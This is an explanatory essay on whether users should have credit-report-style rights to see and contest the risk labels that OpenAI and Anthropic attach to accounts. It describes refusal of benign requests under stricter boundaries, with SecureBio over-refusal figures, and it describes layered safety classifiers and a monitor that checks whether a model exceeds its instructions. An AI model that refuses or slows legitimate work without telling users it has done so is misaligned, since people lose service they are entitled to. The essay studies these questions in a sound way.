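# Should users have the right to contest risk labels that change how an AI assistant treats them?

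## What risk labels are and what they change

A risk label is a stored judgment about a user or an account that changes how an AI assistant treats later requests. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use automated systems to look for dangerous use of their products, and they store some of the findings as labels. A user might be labelled as probably a child, as having asked too often about breaking into computers, or as showing signs of self-harm. Labelled users may get slower answers, a weaker model or tighter filters, and in some cases they lose the service. People in many countries already have legal rights over their credit reports, an older kind of stored judgment, and the dispute is over whether they should have similar rights over risk labels.

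Suppose a programmer spends a week using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to look for security holes in their employer's login system. The work is legal and the employer asked for it, but OpenAI's systems mark many of the requests as potentially risky because finding a hole to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. The next Monday, the programmer asks Codex to rename some spreadsheet columns. The answer is delayed, and a notice appears: "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The renaming is harmless; the delay comes from the previous week's work. The programmer is invented, but OpenAI described the mechanism in a June 2026 help article.

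A request flag is an automated finding about one message or one answer. It can block the answer or have no visible effect, and it doesn't necessarily affect anything the user does afterwards. A risk label can attach to an account after repeated flags. If a harmless request gets worse treatment because of something that happened earlier, a label is the cause.

### How flags become a label

The process begins with a safety classifier, an automated system that sorts messages, answers or accounts into risky and not risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model identifies which entry in OpenAI's list of threats the answer matches, if any, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For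 some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the answering model's internal activity as it generates a response. These can pause the response partway through until another check clears it.

Everything described so far concerns a single exchange. When an account's activity reaches what OpenAI calls "risk thresholds", the company may also send the account to a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to a human reviewer. The review considers signals including apparent malicious intent and escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. OpenAI gives no figures for the thresholds, which vary by product and which it expects to keep changing.

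OpenAI's response depends on the level of concern that reviewers or their systems assign. It may monitor the account more closely, move it into "a more restrictive blocking configuration", or prompt the user to apply to a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted professionals looser limits. It may also cut off access to the model's most advanced biology or cyber capabilities. In cases of higher concern, it suspends or bans the account.

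A risk label can also change the model's own behaviour, which the user would find hard to detect. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusing cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the release, confirms that the company applies a more conservative boundary to accounts "assessed as higher risk". The model ordinarily helps with a good deal of dual-use work, which serves attackers and defenders alike, but it refuses most of it under the stricter boundary. OpenAI does not promise in either document to tell users which boundary is in force, and a refusal under the stricter one presumably looks like any other.

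### How a harmless user gets one

A classifier can mark a harmless request or person as risky (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Tightening it usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. OpenAI's recent models are an example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested them with requests it had sorted in advance into harmful and benign. According to figures OpenAI published, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol let through 33.8% of the harmful requests and refused 1% of the benign ones. Astra, with its safeguards on, let through 17.1% of the harmful requests and refused 4.7% of the benign ones.

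Small error rates matter more once a system adds up the errors. At 4.7%, a biologist who asks 200 harmless questions in a week would get about nine refusals. This rough figure is probably too high, since the test also counted refusals by the model itself, including evasive answers, and not just the classifier flags that feed a label. The errors are also unlikely to fall evenly. A virologist will collect many and a novelist hardly any, because the virologist's harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. A threshold on the number of flags protects people from the occasional mistake but does little for someone whose whole job looks suspicious.

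A risk label can be wrong even when every flag it is based on is right. The programmer's requests last week may well have contained working exploit code, in which case any careful reader would have flagged them too. The mistake is in concluding from the messages that the programmer is a risk. A reviewer couldn't catch it by re-reading the messages and would need to know who was asking and with whose permission. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem, calling account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

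Some interruptions don't reflect on the user. Astra runs with a separate monitor that checks whether the model is exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warned that the safeguards as a whole may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action before continuing. A user whose task has stalled may struggle to tell whether the cause was the request, the model's conduct or the account's history.

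### OpenAI's account-level checks

OpenAI has documented the slowdown the programmer met more fully than any other form of label, at least for a time. According to the June 2026 article, OpenAI ran an additional check because of either the content of the current request or response, or a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems had identified as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks could run on every request the account made to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI added that once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, the checks could apply to the account in both Codex and ChatGPT, so a week of work in Codex could slow down a ChatGPT conversation about holiday plans.

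The user waits while the check runs. If the answer passes, it continues; if it fails, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. In some cases the product offered a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use these checks. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model is called fallback. Here the user chose whether to switch, and OpenAI stated that Codex would not silently switch models through this control. The company also said that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation of its policies, so an account can carry a label without anyone having decided that its owner did anything wrong.

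The checks end automatically once recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has run out. OpenAI gave no fixed length for that period because new activity that looks risky can extend it. The checks are a minor burden for someone who strayed into the subject once, but they might never end for the programmer, because the login security work that led to the label also renews it.

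A user who thought the checks were mistaken could press the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback about a single response, but OpenAI warned that this "does not immediately remove account-level checks". The user could also write to OpenAI Support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. OpenAI offered this route for clearly benign or authorised requests that its systems repeatedly blocked. It did not mention users whose requests were delayed but never blocked, and it did not promise a deadline or a copy of the flags.

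The current version of the article, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, now covers ChatGPT as well as Codex and the API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. It is also much shorter, and most of what OpenAI removed concerned the label:

| | June 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Current content, or a high volume of recent risky requests | No explanation |
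| Reach | Possibly every request; shared between ChatGPT and Codex | "Some requests" |
| Duration | Temporary; new activity can extend it | No explanation |
| Retry on a faster model | Sometimes | Not mentioned |
| Thumbs-down | Helps improve the systems, but does not immediately lift the checks | Helps improve the systems |
| Contact with Support | For repeated blocks | For repeated blocks |

OpenAI may have changed the system or only its description. The Astra system card, published after the June article, still describes measures against whole accounts, so OpenAI almost certainly still uses labels of some kind. But a programmer who sees the notice today and looks it up will find nothing to suggest that last week's work could have caused it.

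### Labels on other companies' customers

Labels can also apply to people who have no account with OpenAI. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's API can attach a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one of its customers, to each request. This lets OpenAI act against that customer alone. Without the identifier, the whole business may lose access because of what one customer typed.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company may revoke access to the model for the organisation or, after human review and warnings, for the single end user. The restriction lasts seven days, and anyone who believes it is mistaken and needs access sooner can contact support.

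The rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which the company currently applies to suspicious biology and chemistry, are harsher. OpenAI may first delay a user's answers while it runs more checks. If it has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from all its models, and *Safety checks* says that "OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI also asks the business to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Short of a call to the police, this block is the heaviest consequence of any label described here, and the only one that a company says outright it cannot reverse. The blocked user may not know that the app uses OpenAI's models.

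### Anthropic's filters and fallback

Anthropic describes a similar label in *Our Approach to User Safety*. Its detection models flag content that may violate its usage policy, and its ordinary safety filters can block a response based on a flag. If a user repeatedly violates the policy, the company may temporarily turn on "enhanced safety filters", which make the detection models more sensitive. It removes them after a period of few or no violations. Anthropic does not specify how many violations count as repeated, how long the period lasts or whether it will tell the user about the change. It admits that these features can produce false positives and false negatives, and invites feedback by email.

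Raising the detector's sensitivity also makes it flag more harmless messages, so a user labeled by mistake will look worse than before. If Anthropic counts those extra flags as violations, the label creates evidence that seems to justify it. The company may well correct for this by judging users against the ordinary setting, but it doesn't say so in its description.

The fallback on Anthropic's strongest public models works differently and is mostly not a label. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 flag a request, the conversation by default moves to a weaker model, Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers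 read everything the model reads, including files, search results and the assistant's memory, so a user can trigger them with text that someone else wrote.

After a flag, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and it may be flagged again if the request that triggered the flag is still there. But the user can see what happened and can often fix the problem by editing the earlier message, whereas a user with a labeled account has nothing comparable to edit.

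### What users say they were not told

OpenAI also sends warnings about "cyber abuse" by email, and complaints about them have collected on its developer forum. The complaints can't show how often the warnings are wrong, since the only account of the work comes from the person who did it, but they are better evidence of what recipients were told. A developer posting as sergeykomlev, who started the thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, had built a tool for exporting customer records from the developer's own system and received a warning roughly a day later. The developer appealed and lost, and by this account was not told which prompt had caused the warning, which policy it had breached, or what to avoid in future. Support treated the outcome as final. Someone who answered in the thread called the suggestion for clearer explanations useful feedback but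 gave no timeline.

In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, another user, horiyuko157, reported writing little but HTML and CSS, the languages of web-page layout, and asked which request had triggered the warning. The reply suggested that an editing program the user had built might have resembled misuse, and pointed to the appeal form. It added that "detailed detection information may not always be available", even after a review. Nobody in either thread explained whether a warning changes how the assistant treats the account afterwards, so the recipients could not tell whether they had a label.

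### Labels about age and distress

Companies also label users for reasons other than misuse, such as age. When OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, its models apply stricter limits to subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges, and refuse romantic role-play.

Distress can produce a flag or a label. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes how, by late 2025, the company was routing the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to models it considered better suited to them. This routing affects the current conversation. For Astra, OpenAI also describes "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations and so can carry a judgment from one to the next. The consequences can also extend beyond the product. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company investigates cases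 with signs of serious real-world harm and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

| Label | What it changes | Can the user see it? | Can the user have it corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age: predicted under 18 (OpenAI) | Stricter limits on sensitive subjects; no romantic role-play | Yes, in the account settings | Yes, by proving age |
| Misuse: account-level checks (OpenAI, June 2026) | Delay and an extra check, possibly on every request | A notice, without the flags behind it | It expires; Support handles repeated blocks |
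| Misuse: higher-risk account (OpenAI) | More refusals and closer monitoring | No promise of notice | No specific route; some users can apply for trusted access |
| Misuse: blocked end user (OpenAI's API, biology and chemistry) | No access to the models | An error, which reaches the app's developer | Not at present |
| Misuse: enhanced safety filters (Anthropic) | More sensitive filters | No promise of notice | Anthropic lifts them after few or no violations; feedback by email |
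| Distress: safety context (OpenAI) | Responses take account of warning signs from earlier conversations | No promise of notice | No stated route |

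## How credit-reporting rights work

The model for credit-style rights is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the US Congress passed in 1970 and has amended several times. It governs how consumer information is collected, shared and used. Banks, phone companies and debt collectors (the Act calls them furnishers) send records about their customers to consumer reporting agencies, the largest of which are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The agencies compile them into files and sell reports to lenders, insurers, employers and landlords. The person in the file is often not the agency's customer, so without a right to see the file, a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

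### From a refusal to a correction

Suppose a bank refuses a nurse a car loan because the nurse's credit report lists an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone with a similar name. Under section 1681m of the Act, the bank has to send the nurse an adverse action notice. Maneesha Mithal, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that these notices explain that consumers can get a free report from the agency the lender used and dispute anything inaccurate in it. The nurse gets the notice without having to request it or suspect an error, which matters because the nurse has to ask for every later step.

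The nurse can then ask the agency for the file. Under section 1681g of the U.S. Code, *Disclosures to consumers*, the agency must disclose the information it holds on the nurse and, in most cases, its sources. It must also name everyone who obtained a report on the nurse in the past year, or in the past two years for employment purposes.

The dispute comes under section 1681i of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The agency must send the dispute and the nurse's evidence to the phone company within five business days, and finish a "reasonable reinvestigation" within 30 days, free of charge. It can take up to 15 more days if the nurse sends new relevant information within those 30 days. Congress replaced the original Act's "a reasonable period of time" with a fixed deadline in 1996.

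The agency must delete or correct the bill if it is wrong or incomplete, or if the agency cannot verify it. The nurse therefore doesn't have to prove that the debt is someone else's, which could be hard. If the phone company has lost its records or never replies, the agency must delete the bill. The agency can restore it only if the phone company certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must tell the nurse within five business days of restoring it. The nurse can also require the agency to tell recent buyers of the report that the bill was deleted.

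If the reinvestigation doesn't settle the dispute, the nurse can add a short statement to the file. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the nurse write it, and must include the statement or a summary in later reports that contain the disputed item. The agency can also end a reinvestigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for instance because the nurse provided too little information. It then has five business days to tell the nurse why and what further information it needs, if any. Accurate negative information stays on the file until it is too old to report.

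Regulators and private lawsuits enforce these rights. Mithal cited a $2.6 million penalty against HireRight, a background-screening company that the FTC had accused of listing the same offence several times for one person and of sending employers the wrong people's records. Private suits are also common. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that consumer protection cases in federal court reached a ten-year peak in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes.

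### The record and the score

The right to see the file does not cover "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". The nurse could see every late payment but not the score an agency had calculated from them. An AI company that followed the same rule would show the programmer the stored flags but not the risk label.

Congress narrowed the gap in 2003. An agency that supplies credit scores must now give a consumer who asks the current or most recent score, its date and the range of possible scores. It must also list, in order of importance, up to four key factors that lowered the score, plus the number of recent credit enquiries if that lowered it too. In 2010 Congress also required lenders that use a score in an adverse decision to include it in the notice. Neither change requires anyone to publish the scoring formula.

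The newer right covers only scores that predict credit behaviour, such as default. It does not cover scores that predict insurance claims, or the ratings that automated mortgage systems produce from credit data and other facts about the borrower. The agency must also warn the consumer that the lender may have used a different score from the one it discloses.

The right to see a score also doesn't necessarily include a right to contest it. The dispute procedure applies to an "item of information" in the file. An agency that distributes another company's score doesn't have to explain it further or process a dispute about it, and need only give the developer's contact details. In practice, the nurse changes the score by correcting the records used to calculate it.

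This works fairly well for credit because so many of the mistakes are in the records. It would not help the programmer, whose flagged messages are genuine but whose label was wrongly inferred from them.

The deletion rule would be awkward to apply for the same reason. A rule that covered only unverifiable messages would remove almost nothing, because OpenAI can confirm in seconds that an account sent a message. A rule that covered unverifiable judgments of intent might remove most misuse labels, because OpenAI usually can't confirm that the sender meant harm. Anyone copying the credit rule would have to choose one of these versions or find a compromise.

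The 100-word statement may be the part of the Act that best fits the programmer's case. The programmer could write, "My employer asked me to test this login system," which is the fact a reviewer lacks. But a dishonest user can type the same sentence, and it won't affect a classifier's output unless someone has designed the system to use such statements.

### Why the Act leaves out a company's own labels

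The Act applies to reports that one business supplies to another. Section 1681a defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency about a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of living, for use in deciding whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, employment or one of a few other listed purposes. The section excludes any report that contains only information about the consumer's dealings with the business making the report.

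A bank that refuses a second loan because the customer defaulted on the first is relying on its own experience, and this Act gives the customer no right to inspect the bank's internal notes. OpenAI's account-level labels are much like those notes, because OpenAI makes them from its own dealings with the user and keeps them for its own use. So the programmer almost certainly has no right under the Act to be notified of the label, see it or have it reinvestigated. European, Colorado and California rules apply under different conditions.

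The Act most likely doesn't apply to the blocked customer of an app built on OpenAI's API either. This case is closer, because the error message tells a third party, the app's developer, something about the customer. But the block still comes from the customer's use of OpenAI's own models, and access to a chatbot is not a loan or a job.

If several AI companies sent their labels to a common service that reported them to others, the service could not rely on the exclusion, because it would be passing on other companies' experiences. Whether the Act applied would still depend on the purpose of the reports. Mithal described how FTC staff approached dozens of information brokers as test customers, then sent warning letters to ten that seemed willing to sell data for credit, insurance or employment decisions without following the Act. A blacklist that AI companies used only to screen new customers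 would be harder to classify, although the Act's listed purposes include some transactions that a consumer starts.

It is sensible to treat internal notes more lightly, because a mistake in one bank's notes affects the customer at that bank, while a mistake at Equifax can affect the customer at every lender in the country. OpenAI's label is closer to the bank's notes, because the programmer can take the work to Claude. But switching helps less if both companies' classifiers flag the same security work, as they may well do.

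### How often credit reports are wrong

The FTC sent the results of the main accuracy study to Congress in December 2012. Researchers from two universities and the credit-scoring company FICO recruited 1,001 people. According to the FTC, the group matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. Each participant reviewed their reports from the three big agencies with a trained associate, looking for errors that could affect their credit. The researchers encouraged anyone who found one to dispute it. They then pulled the reports again, and FICO recalculated the scores.

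| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Got some change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, and so probably cheaper credit | About 50 | 5% |

Most of the score changes were small. About one person in 20 saw a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 saw a change of more than 100.

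The study counted any change after a dispute as a confirmed error. That probably inflates the 21%, since an agency must also delete a true item if the furnisher fails to confirm it. Counting the 56 people whose disputes changed nothing as having no confirmed error biases the figure downward, since some of them were presumably right.

Error rates differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per report or per person. *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports*, a handout for Utah legislators, cites the same FTC study's finding that 2.2% of reports had an error that could change the price of a loan, and displays the share without one, 97.8%. Both the 2.2% and the 5% are fair descriptions, since 2.2% is the chance that a lender who pulls one report gets a seriously wrong one, while 5% is the chance that a person has at least one such report among three. AI companies could likewise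 present their error rates per message or per user.

The FTC later surveyed 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute. Of those, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct, and 84 still believed that at least some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up. Only 56 people in the original study had got no change, so at least 65 of the 121 were among the four in five who got "some change", and evidently not everyone in that group was satisfied. Corrections tended to last, though. The FTC found only two cases in which deleted negative information had reappeared, about 1% of those it checked.

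People also seem to use the right much less without help. The Utah handout cites a 2012 estimate that between 1.3% and 3.9% of people with active credit disputed an item. The estimate came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that shares enforcement of the Act with the FTC. Among the study's participants, who had an associate's help, 26% disputed an item. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most people who could find something to dispute never do.

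### Mass disputes and credit repair

Recent figures cover complaints to the CFPB, not disputes with the credit-reporting agencies. The CFPB forwards complaints from its online portal to companies, which normally have 15 days to respond and can take up to 60. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, 88% of all complaints the bureau received. In 2019 there were about 150,000. The sharpest growth is recent. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, puts the monthly total at about 70,000 in January 2023 and more than 460,000 in October 2025. One person can complain about up to four companies in a single session and can file again later, so the number of people who complained is much lower than 5.8 million.

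The CFPB attributes much of the growth to misuse. The causes it lists, as quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2026), include credit-repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool, influencers who urge followers to file, AI tools that act for individuals, and new businesses that try to raise credit scores by "disputing accurate information on consumers' reports".

The deletion rule makes such disputes worth trying, because even an accurate record of a missed payment comes off the file if nobody verifies it in time. Filing a dispute is free, and section 1681i sets no penalty for losing. A firm with the right software can dispute every negative entry for a thousand clients and get some of them deleted if they go unverified. The CFPB believes that some firms now use its portal instead of the ordinary dispute procedure.

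It is hard to tell how many of the complaints are abusive. In 2025, companies of all kinds returned about 469,800 complaints, roughly 8% of those the CFPB had sent them, because they suspected fraud by the consumer. They returned another 63,200 because the complaints came from or involved an unauthorised third party. But one nationwide agency made more than 90% of the fraud returns. People often complain about all three agencies at once, so the gap probably reflects that agency's criteria more than its complainants.

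The outcomes are also ambiguous. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026), a law-firm commentary, reports that the three agencies closed more than 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, typically a change to a credit file, up from 1.3 million the year before. If nearly all the extra complaints were spurious, relief should have stayed flat. But an agency facing millions of complaints may find it cheaper to delete an entry than to check it. If so, the rise in relief shows only that sending large numbers of complaints gets entries deleted.

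The agencies' handling of disputes doesn't inspire much confidence. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers said they had already tried to fix the problem. Experian confirmed earlier disputes at about that rate or higher, while Equifax did so in around 37% of cases and TransUnion in around 30%. Some consumers may not have filed a dispute first, but the gap between agencies suggests that they also keep or match their records differently. The CFPB also found near-identical replies that agencies had used more than 1,000 times each, and by mid-2025 all three were taking over 50 days on average to respond.

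Regulators have responded mainly by making complaints harder to file. Since February 2026, the CFPB has warned people not to submit a credit-reporting complaint until they have filed a dispute with the credit bureau. In June it announced two-factor authentication, checks on email addresses and phone numbers, and a requirement that third parties disclose their involvement. It is also considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who skipped the dispute. The credit bureaus' trade group had asked for some of these changes and others, including a cap on complaints per phone number, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

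The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, sees the same numbers as evidence that credit files are full of errors and that the agencies don't investigate properly. It expects the extra steps to drive away people with real grievances. NCLC (2026) called the statements that people must now accept before complaining "legally dubious". NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objected that the CFPB had suggested it would pursue people who "abused" the system but hadn't explained how it would recognise abuse.

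The new checks should stop firms that file in other people's names without permission. They will do less to stop a real customer who pays a firm to dispute an accurate record, gives a working phone number and declares the firm's involvement. The agencies can still end that customer's disputes as frivolous, but they must first examine each one closely enough to give a reason, and the firm can send another in seconds.

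## The case for full rights to see, dispute and correct labels

Under full rights, the programmer would get a notice, access to the file, a way to dispute it and a correction, just as the nurse does. The best arguments for this come from legal scholars who wrote about automated decisions, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

The case for these rights starts with the constitutional rule that the US government may not take away a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to answer. By the 2000s, computers at government agencies were ending people's welfare benefits and keeping travellers off planes. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that these systems were undermining due process. Some sent no notice, and others kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so there was little to examine at a hearing. Hearing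 officers also tended to assume that the computer was right. Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a log of each step in a decision, which the agency could use to write a proper notice.

In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Frank Pasquale extended the idea to private companies, using credit scores as their main example. They would let people inspect and correct the data about them, as credit law does. Their audit trail would also record the inferences a system drew from the data, and people could challenge those too, as the programmer needs to do.

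In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that US law should regulate AI systems as a whole and also let individuals contest particular decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains that they distinguish two ways to write such a right. A contestation rule sets the notice, the deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a contestation standard grants the right and leaves the details to whoever runs the process. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is mostly a rule. OpenAI's invitation to write to Support is neither a rule nor a standard, because the company can withdraw it.

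Little of this work seems to address AI assistants yet. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) comes closest, with a proposal that covers closed online accounts as well as jobs, loans and housing. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know why the decision went against them, may have no evidence to test the reason they were given, may have nowhere to take their evidence, may find a forum with no standards for deciding, or may win and see nothing change. The developer who appealed a "cyber abuse" warning without learning which prompt had caused it had a forum but little else that a challenge needs.

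Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who got none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, so it can't show how many labelled users would win if they could see their files.

### What only the user knows

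OpenAI has the programmer's messages but not the employer's email asking for the test. No classifier can detect permission that the messages don't mention, so the programmer is the obvious person to ask.

People also need to know what they are accused of before they can tell which facts would help their appeal. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing a ChatGPT Pro account in June 2026 after scanning their team's own app for vulnerabilities. The user offered this explanation as new context after OpenAI rejected a first appeal, which had apparently left it out. The story may be incomplete, but a reviewer would most want to know that the team owned the app.

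This is a good argument for asking users, though OpenAI still has to decide whether to believe them.

### Errors the company doesn't hear about

Citron noticed that agencies learn mostly from the threats they miss. Officials may study and fix the no-fly algorithm if a terrorist gets past it, but when it matches a four-year-old, probably nobody checks whether it catches too many people. An AI company has similar incentives. Missing a request for help with a bioweapon could cause a scandal, while a wrongly labeled programmer who gets slow answers writes a forum post or cancels a subscription.

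Still, a company has more reason than an agency to avoid errors, because its customers can cancel their subscriptions. Citron herself pointed out that a business would probably discard fraud-detection software that regularly made mistakes. OpenAI also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests, as the SecureBio figures show. But those tests used single requests, so they can't show how many labelled accounts belong to harmless people.

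Appeals could supply some of that information. US courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone by weighing the cost of extra procedure against the person's interest and the errors the procedure would prevent. Citron argued that this test undervalues appeals against software decisions when courts apply it one case at a time. Exposing a software fault is expensive, but the repair then helps everyone in later cases at almost no extra cost. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the same argument about government AI.

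Appeals can reveal some errors that affect many users' labels. If thirty appeals all involve tools for exporting customer records, OpenAI can learn that its classifier confuses exports with theft, and retrain it. But a programmer's letter of authorisation clears only that programmer. The next security tester will need a separate letter, and OpenAI will have to pay for another review. OpenAI could also find the export problem by auditing a random sample of labelled accounts, without giving anyone a right to appeal. Kaminski and Urban would want OpenAI to run audits and also give users that right.

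### Worse service without warning

A user who doesn't know about a label pays full price for a reduced service. A programmer subject to the stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI applies to higher-risk accounts might spend an afternoon rewording requests, or conclude that the model is bad at security work.

Credit cards provide a precedent. In 2008, the FTC acted against CompuCredit, which had cut customers' credit using a scoring model it hadn't disclosed. According to Citron and Pasquale, the model penalised people for using their cards for things such as personal counselling, and the FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices. CompuCredit judged its customers from its own records, much as OpenAI does.

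Some AI users object to being switched to a different model without their agreement. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of paying users when ChatGPT began moving emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep the older model GPT-4o, includes a category for demands that users should know about such routing and have a say in it. This evidence doesn't show how many people would use a right to dispute labels, because the routing depended on the conversation and didn't require a stored label, and campaigners aren't typical users.

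On its own, the argument about hidden labels supports only a right to be told about them. Users who know their account is under stricter limits can plan around those limits or use another tool, even if they can't remove the label.

### Users who can't easily leave

Stewart argues that companies owe more procedure to people who rely on a decision and have few alternatives. Some AI users are in that position. The programmer's employer may pay for Codex and forbid staff to paste code into anything else, and a student may have only the assistant their university provides. A freelancer, by contrast, can open an account with a rival in minutes.

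Citron and Pasquale feared a spiral of falling scores, which would be worse than dependence on one company. They imagine a young woman who can't find a job after college, which lowers her "employability" score. She takes part-time work at a fast-food restaurant, her credit score falls, and the low scores keep her out of better jobs. That spiral requires scores that many companies use, so it is unlikely to start with OpenAI's labels unless companies begin to share them.

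### The programmer's four rights in practice

OpenAI does not offer the programmer all four rights, but credit law and the due-process literature contain enough detail to sketch how they might work. The deadlines here are illustrative:

| Right | What is sent | By whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | What has changed and in which products, the reason, the expected end date, and how to dispute it | OpenAI | Monday, with the first delayed answer |
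| Access | The flagged requests with dates and categories, the label, and whether a person reviewed it | OpenAI | Wednesday, two days after the programmer asks |
| Dispute | A letter from the employer naming the login system and the dates of the test | The programmer | Thursday |
| Correction | A decision with reasons and, if the programmer wins, an end to the checks in both Codex and ChatGPT | OpenAI | The following Tuesday, three working days later |

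The notice would need to be more specific than the one the programmer saw. The developer who started *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* asked OpenAI to supply the details missing from its warning. The flagged request alone would show the programmer that the login work caused the flag.

Access to the file would go further, but it need not reveal how the classifier works. Citron and Pasquale would prefer scoring methods to be public, but where a company has good reason to keep its methods secret, they would let neutral experts examine them in confidence. The programmer would then see which requests counted against the account, and an expert would check whether the threshold made sense. Opponents argue that even a list of flagged requests would help people evade the classifier.

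OpenAI could adapt an existing channel for the dispute. It accepts appeals against account warnings through a link in the warning email or an online form, and asks for the account's ID numbers and any relevant context. Having seen the file, the programmer would know what context to provide.

Credit law allows 30 days for a reinvestigation, which would be far too long for a disputed risk label. OpenAI limits some API users for seven days over suspicious cybersecurity activity, so a 30-day review could end three weeks after the restriction expired. Lifting the restriction during the review would solve that problem, but it would also let an attacker regain access by filing a dispute. A short deadline is safer, though it requires more staff.

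Automation could reduce the cost of review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that a language model take the user's explanation in conversation and summarise it for a human reviewer, but the reviewer might accept the summary without checking it. Citron would train reviewers to expect computer errors and require them to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer's findings.

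Correction is the hardest right to design. OpenAI would have to remove the label and record the employer's permission, or next week's tests would bring the label back. It would also need a rule for doubtful cases. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI can rarely prove intent, so a milder rule would only require it to check the letter and, if it kept the label, explain why the letter wasn't enough.

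### A company's freedom to choose its customers

Opponents of these rights can reply that a private company may decide whom it serves and how. Citron and Pasquale concede that constitutional due process doesn't bind credit bureaus, because the bureaus aren't arms of the state. They argue that its values should still guide the regulation of scoring, but one of their reasons, that much of the bureaus' business depends on government support for housing finance, doesn't transfer well to chatbots.

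Stewart's better answer is that US law already imposes procedures on private companies. One of Stewart's examples, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, fits AI accounts more closely than the Fair Credit Reporting Act does. It entitles a rejected loan applicant to the lender's reasons, even if the lender relied only on its own records. So Congress can regulate a company's private judgments about its customers. But Congress passed that Act to stop discrimination in lending, and anyone who wants a similar law for AI accounts has to show a problem serious enough to justify it.

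The rights also differ in how much they limit a company's freedom. A duty to give notice would leave OpenAI free to slow down any user, provided it told them. A duty to correct labels could force it to help write exploit code for someone it still distrusts, and OpenAI would take much of the blame if that person then attacked a hospital. The objection that these rights restrict companies is therefore weak against notice but strong against any rule that lets an outsider order OpenAI to lift a label.

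### Slow answers and refused loans

The other objection is that a slow answer matters much less than a refused loan. If each check took 30 seconds and the programmer sent 60 requests a day, the label would delay the programmer by half an hour a day. That is a nuisance, but the nurse may have to go without a car. Stewart limits the proposal to decisions with "material adverse effects", and a short delay might not qualify.

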